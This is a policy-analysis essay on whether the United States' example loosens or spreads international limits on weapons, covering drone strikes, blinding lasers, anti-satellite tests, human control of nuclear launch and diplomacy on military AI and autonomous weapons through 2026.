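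Most of the strikes would probably have happened without the American example. Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso have bombed rebels inside their own borders, as governments have done since they first had aircraft. Morocco, which killed a commander of the Polisario Front in June 2026, is fighting over territory it claims. These cases fit the rivalry view if "rival" includes an armed group at home.

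By contrast, the American role looks substantial in the killing of suspects in countries where the attacking state is not at war. Israel would have continued such killings anyway, but it was a small state and the Security Council had condemned them. The United States, as the most powerful country, was best placed to object to the practice. By adopting it instead, it also made criticism awkward for its allies. Britain might never have killed Khan without American aircraft and intelligence, and an ally that took a similar legal position. This supports the erosion view, although it involves far fewer countries than the spread of drones would suggest.

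American practice most strongly influenced what governments could say without facing consequences. It did not force other states to follow it, since Pakistan could oppose foreign strikes while carrying out its own, and China could decline to strike. But a government that wants to kill someone across a border can now justify it with phrases already in use, and its critics have no treaty on drones to cite in response.

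## When a leading state's restraint is copied

American drone strikes made it easier for other governments to defend their own strikes. If a leading state's example can loosen limits in this way, its restraint should help limits spread. No other government copied Obama's tighter rules for drone strikes, but those rules were internal. In four other cases, the United States publicly accepted a limit, and other governments could adopt the same limit by treaty, pledge or statement.

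### Blinding lasers

A strong enough laser can burn a soldier's retina and blind him permanently from as far as a kilometre away. Sweden first proposed banning such weapons in 1973, but in the 1980s most governments thought they were science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). By January 1995, 25 states supported a ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Only the United States opposed any ban. Its delegate argued that the difficulties a ban would cause for the ordinary lasers armies use to measure distances and mark targets outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Since the conference was likely to require consensus, this objection could have stopped the ban.

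The Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September 1995, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna. Human Rights Watch had by then exposed ten American laser programmes, and 51 members of Congress had written to the defense secretary, William Perry. Six weeks after the reversal, the conference adopted a protocol that prohibits using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

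The United States also cancelled a laser rifle that the army had just begun to buy, in a programme expected to cost $250 million (Arkin, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, 1995). This was a real but small sacrifice. A senior Pentagon official said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people, and American negotiators won an exemption for injuries from lasers aimed at optical equipment.

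Sweden and the Red Cross had led the effort for a ban, and 37 states already supported one when the negotiating committee first met. The United States contributed mainly by no longer blocking the effort, so other states were not really following its example.

China is the only state that plausibly followed the American reversal. In spring 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser that could "injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant", and the Chinese government had not stated a position on a ban. At the conference China agreed to negotiate and criticised one draft as too weak, and the company reportedly withdrew its product. But other governments had also lobbied China, so the American reversal may not have been decisive.

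The protocol on blinding laser weapons had 111 members by March 2025, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. In November 2015 Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state had used such a weapon in war. About two weeks later the Chinese army's newspaper reported that China had been updating its "blinding laser weapons", according to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site. An American official worried that this broke the protocol, but the protocol does not ban developing or stockpiling the weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

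Campaigners have cited the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argues that the stigma attached to the banned lasers may have restrained even states that never joined. Crootof thinks the ban worked because states gave up so little. Armies could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily, and the ban's scope was clear. By contrast, autonomous weapons are already in service and can do things no human operator can, and violations of a ban on them would be hard to identify.

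### Anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile, leaving more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The following April, the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out such tests.

The US promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests mostly confirmed what the country was already doing. The United States had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes the pledge as making an implicit policy explicit. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) adds that Washington had not said since the Cold War that it intended to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile. The United States could still test such missiles without destroying a satellite, develop them, and use them in war. It relies heavily on satellites, so it has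 more to gain than most countries from keeping orbits clear.

Canada followed in May 2022 and New Zealand in July, and nine countries had joined by the end of the year. Sooi's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) counted 37 states by October 2023, including the United States and 27 members of the European Union. By January 2025 the total had grown by only one, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

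The evidence that these governments were copying the United States is unusually direct. Japan said it decided after considering the American announcement, and an official from an unnamed Western state told Sooi that the American pledge had led to their own country's pledge.

Russia, China and India, the only other states that have carried out such tests, did not join. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the pledge, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and India abstained. Russia called the pledge a ploy to deny other states a "shield" for their satellites, and China considered it too narrow. Yet both also signed a joint statement calling such pledges a step in the right direction, though an insufficient one.

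Russia's suspicion has some basis. In the repeated game, a rival that depends less on satellites gains less from mutual restraint, and it is more tempted to break the limit because in a war it might want to destroy the satellites guiding American forces. A Chinese expert told Sooi that a state fighting for survival would consider using these weapons regardless of what it had signed.

By Finnemore and Sikkink's criterion, three of the four critical states have therefore not made the pledge. China's 2007 anti-satellite test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. Another test like that would endanger the satellites of every country that has made the pledge.

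### Human control of nuclear launch

In June 2022 Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI, and encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same. A few weeks later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They called this long-standing policy, so none of them gave anything up by promising it.

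China made such a statement in November 2024, when Xi and Biden met, more than two years after the Western paper. It had previously resisted doing so in public, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the Western promise, which also covers the information that leaders rely on to decide. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand over control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

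Russia, India and Pakistan have since made their own statements, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Their wording varies. Russia says human judgment plays "a decisive role", and Pakistan says it supports the principle. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made such statements, all but Israel and North Korea. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, although a month later it rescinded the Biden guidance that prohibited taking people out of nuclear decisions. Congress had by then also adopted the principle of human action as national policy.

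The same fact sheet reports that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Mexico, demanding that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. These systems are the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, but China did not.

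A government could accept human control over the launch decision and still object to a demand that covers the whole system. This might explain Russia's vote, but it explains the American, British and French votes less well, because those governments had already promised human involvement in everything critical to the decision. Klare reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) that the United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime". Britain and France did not oppose that resolution, so they probably objected to the nuclear text in particular. All four governments seem willing to state the limit in their own words but not to let other states define it, even in a nonbinding resolution.

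A limit of this kind spreads easily because each government decides what it means and outsiders cannot check compliance. It is easy to abandon, too. In the 2022 paper, the three Western powers also promised to maintain their moratoriums on nuclear test explosions. In autumn 2025 Trump told the Department of War to resume testing, and Russia said it would test if the United States did, according to Bjertén and Varella's *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (2025). A rival can therefore make its restraint depend on the leading state's.

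### The Political Declaration on military AI

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at The Hague in February 2023. Endorsing states agree that their military AI should comply with international law and operate under "a responsible human chain of command and control". They also agree to test their systems rigorously, train their users and reduce bias. The declaration bans no weapon, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already required much of this, so the United States gave up nothing specific.

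By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to the Lieber Institute's paper of the same name. The number reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia did not endorse it, and China had not joined the 2016 declaration on drones either. A commentator on a later text, quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, thinks Beijing finds phrases such as "responsible use" vague and fears that such documents will preserve a Western lead.

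The Trump administration appears not to have withdrawn from the 2023 declaration or promoted it. In February 2026 it declined to endorse a similar text at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). A state that endorsed the declaration to please Washington would now have little reason to act on it, but would also gain nothing by renouncing it.

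### Whether the followers gave anything up

A sceptic could say that the followers gave up only what they did not have.

| Limit | What the United States gave up | Who followed, and how fast | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | A laser rifle entering production | 43 other states approved the ban within six weeks, though most already supported it | Russia already supported it, and China joined |
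| Anti-satellite tests | Tests it had not carried out since 2008 | 36 states in 18 months, then almost none | Neither China nor Russia |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Nothing it planned to do | Four more nuclear-armed states in under four years | China and Russia, each in its own words |
| Political Declaration | Nothing specific | 47 endorsers after nine months | Neither China nor Russia |

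The objection is strongest for anti-satellite tests, because none of the followers had carried one out. Even so, governments did not treat the pledge as trivial. South Korean officials considered its effect on their own and their adversaries' capabilities. Nearly 120 of the states that voted for the UN resolution had not made the pledge by October 2023. A Philippine official told Sooi that the states able to carry out such tests should be the ones to renounce them. A South African diplomat said that poorer countries lacked the experts to judge what they would be giving up, and resented richer ones telling them not to reach the same level. A promise not to acquire a weapon can also matter later, when more countries can build it.

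The nuclear case fails as evidence of copied restraint for a different reason. The states that followed had nuclear weapons, but none is known to have wanted a machine to launch them. Only the laser ban required both the United States and a rival to give up a product, and armies had other ways to do much the same job.

### Allies and rivals

Some states that were not allies also copied American restraint. Costa Rica and EU members outside NATO, such as Ireland and Austria, joined the anti-satellite pledge, and China accepted two of the four limits. But most states that clearly followed an American example were allies or friendly democracies, and they followed quickly.

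Verification does not explain which limits rivals accepted, because the anti-satellite pledge they rejected was easier to check than the nuclear statement they accepted. American officials called the pledge verifiable because many countries can detect a missile launch and the debris it leaves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Nobody outside a government can check who or what decides on a nuclear launch. Rivals probably accepted the nuclear statement because it required no change in their plans, and rejected the pledge because it would have restricted a weapon that is more useful against the United States than against them.

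The American example therefore seems to have spread limits to much the same governments that copied American exceptions to limits. The CIA's partners and the allies that adopted American arguments about drones were also mostly states that already worked closely with Washington. But a limit depends more on rivals' cooperation than an exception does. Britain could use the American argument to justify killing a suspect in Syria whatever Russia thought of it, while a country that gives up anti-satellite tests gets cleaner orbits only if Russia, China and India refrain as well.

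## How other governments have responded on military AI since 2025

The United States promoted mild, voluntary limits on military AI until the end of 2024, then publicly turned against several of them, so other governments' behaviour can be compared before and after. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in December 2024 but against the next version in November 2025. In February 2026 it declined to endorse a summit declaration, having endorsed the previous two. If the erosion view is right, US partners and undecided governments should have started to move the same way. The evidence covers only about a year and consists mostly of votes and endorsements, which governments can easily give or withhold.

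### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 governments endorsed the document from the 2023 summit in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the document, and the total was 40 by the end of the month. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents and China only the first, but neither endorsed the third.

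This drop of about a third is the best evidence for the erosion view in the diplomatic record, because delegates themselves connected it to Washington. According to Dawn, they said that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the future of the alliance, had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. These governments seem to have been unsure where they would stand with the United States, much as doubts about American protection may have influenced the states that left the mine treaty. They had not been persuaded that armies need no limits, so their hesitation does not quite fit the mechanism that the erosion view describes.

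The 2026 declaration was also more concrete than earlier texts, which made some governments uncomfortable. It set out about twenty principles on matters such as chains of command, testing and sharing information about national oversight. Some of the governments that stayed away might therefore have done so even if the United States had signed.

Most of the closest American allies with large armed forces endorsed the declaration without the United States, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine. The Netherlands also signed, although its defence minister compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

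### Who changed sides at the United Nations

The General Assembly votes on two texts. Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons since 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea have led one on other military uses of AI since 2024. Each text goes through the First Committee and then the full Assembly, and the two counts differ mainly because different delegations are present. In 2024, support for the autonomous weapons text rose from 161 states in the committee to 166 in the Assembly because five states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted for it only in the Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Comparing a committee vote in one year with an Assembly vote in another is therefore misleading.

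| Votes in favour | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee | 164 | 161 | 156 |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly | 152 | 166 | 164 |
| Military AI, committee | no text | 165 | 166 |
| Military AI, Assembly | no text | 159 | 167 |

Support for the resolution on autonomous weapons went back up to 163 states in the 2026 committee vote, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

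Three states changed their vote on military AI in the UN General Assembly when the United States did, but total support still rose by eight. The General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists the United States, Israel, Burundi and Argentina among the 159 states that voted for the military AI text in December 2024. A year later, the United Nations recorded votes against it from the United States, Israel and Burundi, while Argentina abstained. The other two opponents, Russia and North Korea, had voted no both times.

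The same three states, and no others, moved toward the American side on autonomous weapons. Israel abstained in 2024 and voted no in 2025. Burundi and Argentina had neither opposed the text nor abstained in 2024, but in 2025 Burundi voted no and Argentina abstained.

Argentina's change is probably weak evidence of its views on military AI, because it has been following the United States on unrelated subjects too. In 2024 both countries abstained on a resolution about a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East, and in 2025 both voted against it. Israel also often votes with the United States, and in 2025 the two were alone in opposing a text on preventing an arms race in space. Burundi is harder to explain because it is neither a close American ally nor a developer of advanced weapons, and the voting records do not include its reasons.

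Other states moved the other way. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed 15 countries that abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Eight of them neither abstained nor voted no in 2025: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine, India, Syria and Fiji. Some may have missed the vote, but none joined the United States in voting no. That same year, fear of Russia led the three Baltic states to give notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it did not lead them to oppose the autonomous weapons resolution, which restricted nothing.

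India was one of five states that voted against the resolution in committee in 2023, according to the United Nations, and it abstained in 2024. Its position may have softened partly because the text became milder. Stop Killer Robots complains in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the 2025 version ordered no new round of consultations in New York and instead pointed governments back to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum India has long preferred.

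The military AI text that Washington rejected was also very mild, and its main new element was three days of informal discussion in Geneva. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation nevertheless warned that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". It called the United States the "gold standard" for the use of AI, said the US military had been the first to publish a policy on autonomy in weapons, and welcomed talks on the subject outside the UN. So the Americans objected to the forum and to international control, but took credit for the kind of rules that the resolution was meant to encourage.

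The sponsors continued their effort. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate told the committee in 2025 that 63 states had joined as co-sponsors, about as many as the year before. The three days of discussion took place in June 2026, as Klare (2026) reports, and the United States did not attend.

### From 42 states ready to negotiate to 76

Since 2024, a group of government experts under the CCW has worked on a "rolling text", a draft of elements that a treaty on autonomous weapons might contain. The group's Dutch chair revised the draft after each session. The campaign's research arm counted the governments that said they were ready to start negotiating a legal instrument on that basis, a step that commits them slightly more than a vote does.

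Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces how this support grew. In September 2025 Brazil made a joint statement on behalf of 42 countries, and by the end of that year 46 had expressed support. Another 26 did so at the March 2026 session and four more in September, bringing the total to 76. Seventy of these are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

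This happened while the United States was turning against international rules, so it is evidence against a general erosion of support. The 76 states are also 39% of the UN's members, more than the one third or so at which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms tend to tip. But their figure refers to states that have adopted a norm, and a government that is ready to negotiate has not yet done so. Some of these governments also spoke through joint statements by groups such as the African Group, which commit each member less than a statement of its own.

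Broader counts are less useful. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument in general terms. Some of the 76 states are not among the 130, because they accept the draft as a starting point but have not said that the result must be binding.

The most active states are also more sceptical of a legal instrument than the rest. Of the 26 countries that spoke five times or more at the March session, 13 supported one, eight did not and five had not declared a position. Russia spoke most often, and the United States was also among the five most frequent speakers. If the norm's practical goal depends most on the states that build these weapons, support is growing fastest among the states that matter least to that goal.

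Pakistan is an exception. India is its long-standing armed rival, and both used drones when they fought in May 2025, yet Pakistan was among the most frequent speakers in March and strongly supported negotiations. This is compatible with the rivalry view, because a state that expects its adversary to be ahead in a technology has reason to want a limit that binds them both, even if it would not restrain itself alone.

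### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The experts' mandate ran out in 2026. Their last session was due to end on 4 September, and the next day nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report left out much of the progress made in the talks but was still a sufficient basis for a treaty. The decision on whether to negotiate one fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November.

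Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations there. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but his account of the outcome matches the news agencies' reports.

On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. Later in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. But by Thursday evening objectors had put every operative part of the plan in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. They proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Another debate led to a sentence suggesting that the new instrument would mostly clarify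 existing law.

On Friday afternoon the delegates, by then meeting behind closed doors, discussed a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed able to explain. The treaty's supporters kept making concessions overnight. The protocol became an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the text still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, but both were gone by 3:30. Russia had reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would let him accept negotiations of any kind.

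The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the expert group will meet during 2027 and 2028, and governments will wait until the instrument is drafted to decide whether it should be binding. At the conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

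Both governments had held these positions for years, so the conference is better evidence of what a veto can do than of American influence. Even if the United States had supported the seven states, Russia alone could have stopped the mandate by withholding its consent. In the laser talks of 1995, by contrast, the United States was the only opponent, so its change of mind removed the obstacle.

American support might still have mattered indirectly. If the United States had not also resisted, Russia would have been blocking the talks against every other major military power except perhaps China, and governments sometimes give way to avoid that kind of isolation. We cannot tell from one conference how much difference this made.

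### Whether the outcome was a step forward

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule made an immediate mandate for a treaty impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on a binding agreement. He repeated the appeal in a video message to the conference, according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

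The optimists' case has some merit. The experts' old mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and their new one is to produce the instrument itself. Russia and the United States have accepted a text whose stated purpose is to produce an agreement by a set date.

Campaigners consider this an illusion of progress. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments had pushed "the can down the road" for two more years. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The critics' best argument is that the consensus rule still applies to every later step. A state that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also refuse "binding" in 2028, and by then armies will have had two more years to buy weapons that a treaty would restrict.

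The critics seem to be right, at least about the law. The new mandate commits no government to any limit, and the two that did most to weaken it made no concessions in return. But a norm can survive without a treaty, and nobody at the conference is reported to have argued that machines should be free of human control.

### Routes around the veto

The supporters have at least two other ways to write a treaty, one of them within the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 any member may propose a new protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general then asks all members for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference, which no single state can prevent and which states outside the convention may also attend.

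Seventy members had already declared themselves ready to negotiate, five more than the rule requires. But they had agreed to do so by the usual route, with the great powers taking part, and some might not vote to negotiate without them. Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. An opponent who came to the conference could therefore argue that it still had a veto over any new protocol.

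The other way is to negotiate outside the CCW, as the supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties did. Several governments that proposed negotiations in November, including Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, also promoted those earlier bans. They could draft a strict text among themselves or ask the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, to open negotiations. Løvold thinks states serious about the subject now have no other choice.

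If the mine treaty is a guide, such a text would commit many governments but not the main producers. It would also be harder to carry out than the mine treaty, because inspectors can count and destroy mines, while a change of software may make a drone autonomous. Supporters would have to choose between a treaty that most users would ignore at first and further talks in which those users can block any rule. No government appears to have formally launched either by early December 2026.

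### What armies have fielded

Campaigners cited by ABC News say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. Deen lists more wars with autonomous weapons, including Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. The accounts differ partly because they count different things.

Many of the drones described as autonomous in Ukraine steer themselves only for the last few hundred metres of the flight. A pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, and the drone can then hit it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Directive 3000.09 would class this weapon as semi-autonomous and Russia's V2U, which reportedly finds its own targets, as autonomous. The two types can use much the same hardware, so an outsider who finds the wreckage may not be able to tell which way the crew used it.

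Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones, and autonomy is a way to keep hitting targets despite the jamming, so neither army needed an American example to pursue it. Ukraine's diplomatic positions have also been only loosely connected to its military practice. It abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, supported the military AI text the same month and endorsed the REAIM declaration in 2026, while its engineers were trying to make drones more independent of their pilots.

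A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that they had been programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone. Turkey abstained in votes on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the American shift from a friendlier position in the first two votes to a hostile one in the third does not seem to have affected its vote.

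In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli military program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is accurate, human approval had become close to a formality more than a year before Israel changed its votes at the UN.

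Israel's votes therefore followed the American ones, but its conduct predated the American change of vote. In December 2024, months after the report, Israel still voted for the resolution on military AI. Its 2025 vote against the resolution made its diplomacy more consistent with its practice. The American "no" made that vote easier, since Israel would otherwise have joined only Russia, North Korea and, as it turned out, Burundi in opposing the resolution.

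On compliance, the evidence favours the rivalry view. The best-documented users of military AI were all at war, and they began using it before 2025. Supporters of the erosion view could point out that American opposition to a treaty also began before 2025, but Russia had opposed one for just as long.

### What allies have done with their own rules

Allies at peace are a better test of American influence because no enemy is forcing their hand. Their rules mostly date from before 2025.

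| Ally | Main rule | Since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021 and kept in a 2024 revision | Kept the principles and bought an American targeting system |
| Britain | A 2022 policy that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets | Kept the policy and planned a digital network to link sensors and weapons by 2027 |
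| Japan | A stated intention not to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons | Tightened, with new guidelines in June 2025 |
| South Korea | No treaty commitment, but a leading role in REAIM and the UN text | Kept that role, and exempted defence from its civilian AI law |
| European Union | A 2021 rule that denies defence research money to lethal weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people | Kept the rule, and its AI Act does not cover military systems |

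Japan is the clearest case of a US ally moving away from the American approach. Its defence ministry's guidelines sort projects that use AI by risk. If the AI helps select targets, officials must check that the system complies with international law and leaves room for human involvement, and projects that fail this check may not go ahead. Japan set these limits even though it depends on the United States for its defence and has China, North Korea and Russia as neighbours, which on the rivalry view gives it as much reason as most countries to loosen its rules.

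However, the guidelines govern research and development, and Japan was not close to fielding the weapons they exclude. It may have given up as little as the states that renounced anti-satellite tests without ever having carried one out.

The exemptions for military systems in European and South Korean law are not evidence of erosion. Legislators excluded the armed forces from rules written for civilian products and removed no earlier military limit. The EU agreed on its exemption in 2023 and 2024, before the American turn, chiefly because member states regard defence as their own business. South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024.

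Governments are clearly adopting military AI faster. Britain's defence review of June 2025 called for faster use of AI and autonomy, and other European governments have ordered large numbers of attack drones since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A policy that requires human involvement "appropriate" to the context can keep the same wording while commanders come to consider less and less involvement appropriate. If allied limits weaken, they will most likely weaken this way, and the change would not show up in vote counts or lists of endorsements.

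### Abandoning a limit and declining to sign one

Many claims that military AI norms are collapsing rely on counting all negative acts together. It helps to check which norms each government had accepted before.

About twenty states that endorsed the Seoul document did not endorse the one from A Coruña, but they have not renounced their earlier endorsement. Neither has China, which stopped endorsing the summit documents one summit before the United States did.

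Israel, Burundi and Argentina changed their votes, but only on resolutions that ask governments to talk and to work towards an instrument. None of them gave up a restriction on its own forces in doing so. Russia gave up nothing either, since it has opposed a treaty throughout and its drones break no specific rule it had accepted.

The clearest case of a government abandoning a limit is the United States, which rescinded the Biden administration's guidance in 2026. No other government appears to have repealed a national limit on military AI since 2025. That is only somewhat reassuring, because few governments had precise limits to repeal. A broad promise of human involvement rarely prevents a purchase, so governments have little reason to withdraw it.

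The American refusal may do more harm to future commitments than to existing ones. Governments that would have signed a stronger text at A Coruña or accepted a protocol in Geneva have lost the chance for now, and that loss does not show up as a change in their positions. The 2026 drop in endorsements is the only clear sign of such an effect so far, and it is a modest one.

### Whether American suppliers carry American terms abroad

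Allies could also adopt American practice by buying American software, whatever they say in public. In the spring of 2025 NATO announced that it had bought a version of Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its military headquarters. American forces later used Maven, which is targeting software, against Iran. In September 2025 Britain signed a partnership with Palantir.

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause applies to contracts between the US government and its suppliers, not to foreign militaries that buy from the same companies. A British officer who uses American software is still bound by British policy. The clause could affect other countries only if suppliers responded by dropping their restrictions for all customers to avoid maintaining several sets of terms.

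Companies had started to loosen their own limits on military AI before the clause existed. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes applied to customers anywhere. Competition for defence work probably explains them better than orders from Washington, but they still allow allies to buy from the largest American firms with fewer conditions than before.

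American suppliers can also limit how foreign militaries use their technology. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its cloud and AI services, after press reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a massive scale. Microsoft could do this because Israel was a foreign customer. A company that did the same to the Pentagon would now risk losing its contracts, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to ensure that suppliers cannot disable systems the military depends on.

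The memorandum protects only American forces. An ally that relies on American software has no such protection from the supplier or from Washington. In March 2025 the United States put pressure on Ukraine's government by suspending some intelligence and access to American satellite images for about a week. Other allies noticed, and some have looked for suppliers at home. France's defence ministry, for instance, signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral the following winter. So far, allies' dependence seems to have given the United States more power over their ability to fight than over the rules they follow when fighting.

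The habits that come with the software may be an exception. Bode and Huelss's argument about air defence applies well to a shared targeting system. If the program queues proposed targets for an officer to approve or reject one by one, that becomes the normal form of human control for everyone who uses it, including armies that never discussed whether it was enough. NATO's use of Maven is the obvious place to look for this. The useful evidence would be how long officers of different nations spend on each target and whether their own governments' rules affect that time, but NATO has not published such figures.

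## Which conditions let a norm survive a leading state's refusal

Hardly any government has given up a stated limit on military AI since 2025, but few of those limits have faced a serious test. Older cases are better evidence, because in most of them some governments kept a limit the United States refused while others loosened it or withdrew. Eight conditions might explain the difference: a clear rule, visible breaches, legal penalties, little military need, willing sponsors, a leading state that denies or excuses its conduct, distance from that state's operations, and no armed rival as a neighbor.

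### A clear line and visible breaches

Governments can agree that a state has broken a rule only if they agree on what the rule prohibits. The mine ban is the clearest of the older limits, since members may not use antipersonnel mines in any circumstances. The torture ban also allows no exceptions, but American lawyers could argue about what counted as "severe". The cluster munitions treaty is clear about members' own use of the weapons but not about helping an ally that uses them. The law on killing suspects abroad depended partly on when a threat was "imminent", and governments interpreted that word broadly.

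Visibility matters because people can condemn only the violations they know about. Mines and bomblets stay in the ground, where investigators can photograph them. Secrecy delayed public criticism of the CIA's prisons for years. Reporters could find the crater left by a drone strike but not the intelligence behind it. Visibility does little, however, to restrain a government that has decided to accept the criticism. The five states that left the mine treaty did so openly, by formal notice.

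### Penalties that officials fear

Schmidt and Sikkink distinguish between having a law and expecting it to be enforced, and attribute much of the European resistance to the CIA programme to that expectation. Courts also made American methods less useful to allies. A Spanish court threw out a terrorism suspect's sentence because the evidence came from American interrogations. In 2010 a London court ordered the release of files on a former Guantánamo prisoner, although the British government warned that this would damage intelligence sharing.

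Both weapons treaties require members to punish violations at home, though many members have passed no specific law. These penalties last only while a state remains a member. Poland and Finland left the mine treaty lawfully, so no court had grounds to stop them. The torture ban binds states whether or not they belong to a treaty, so a state cannot leave it in this way.

### What a state gives up

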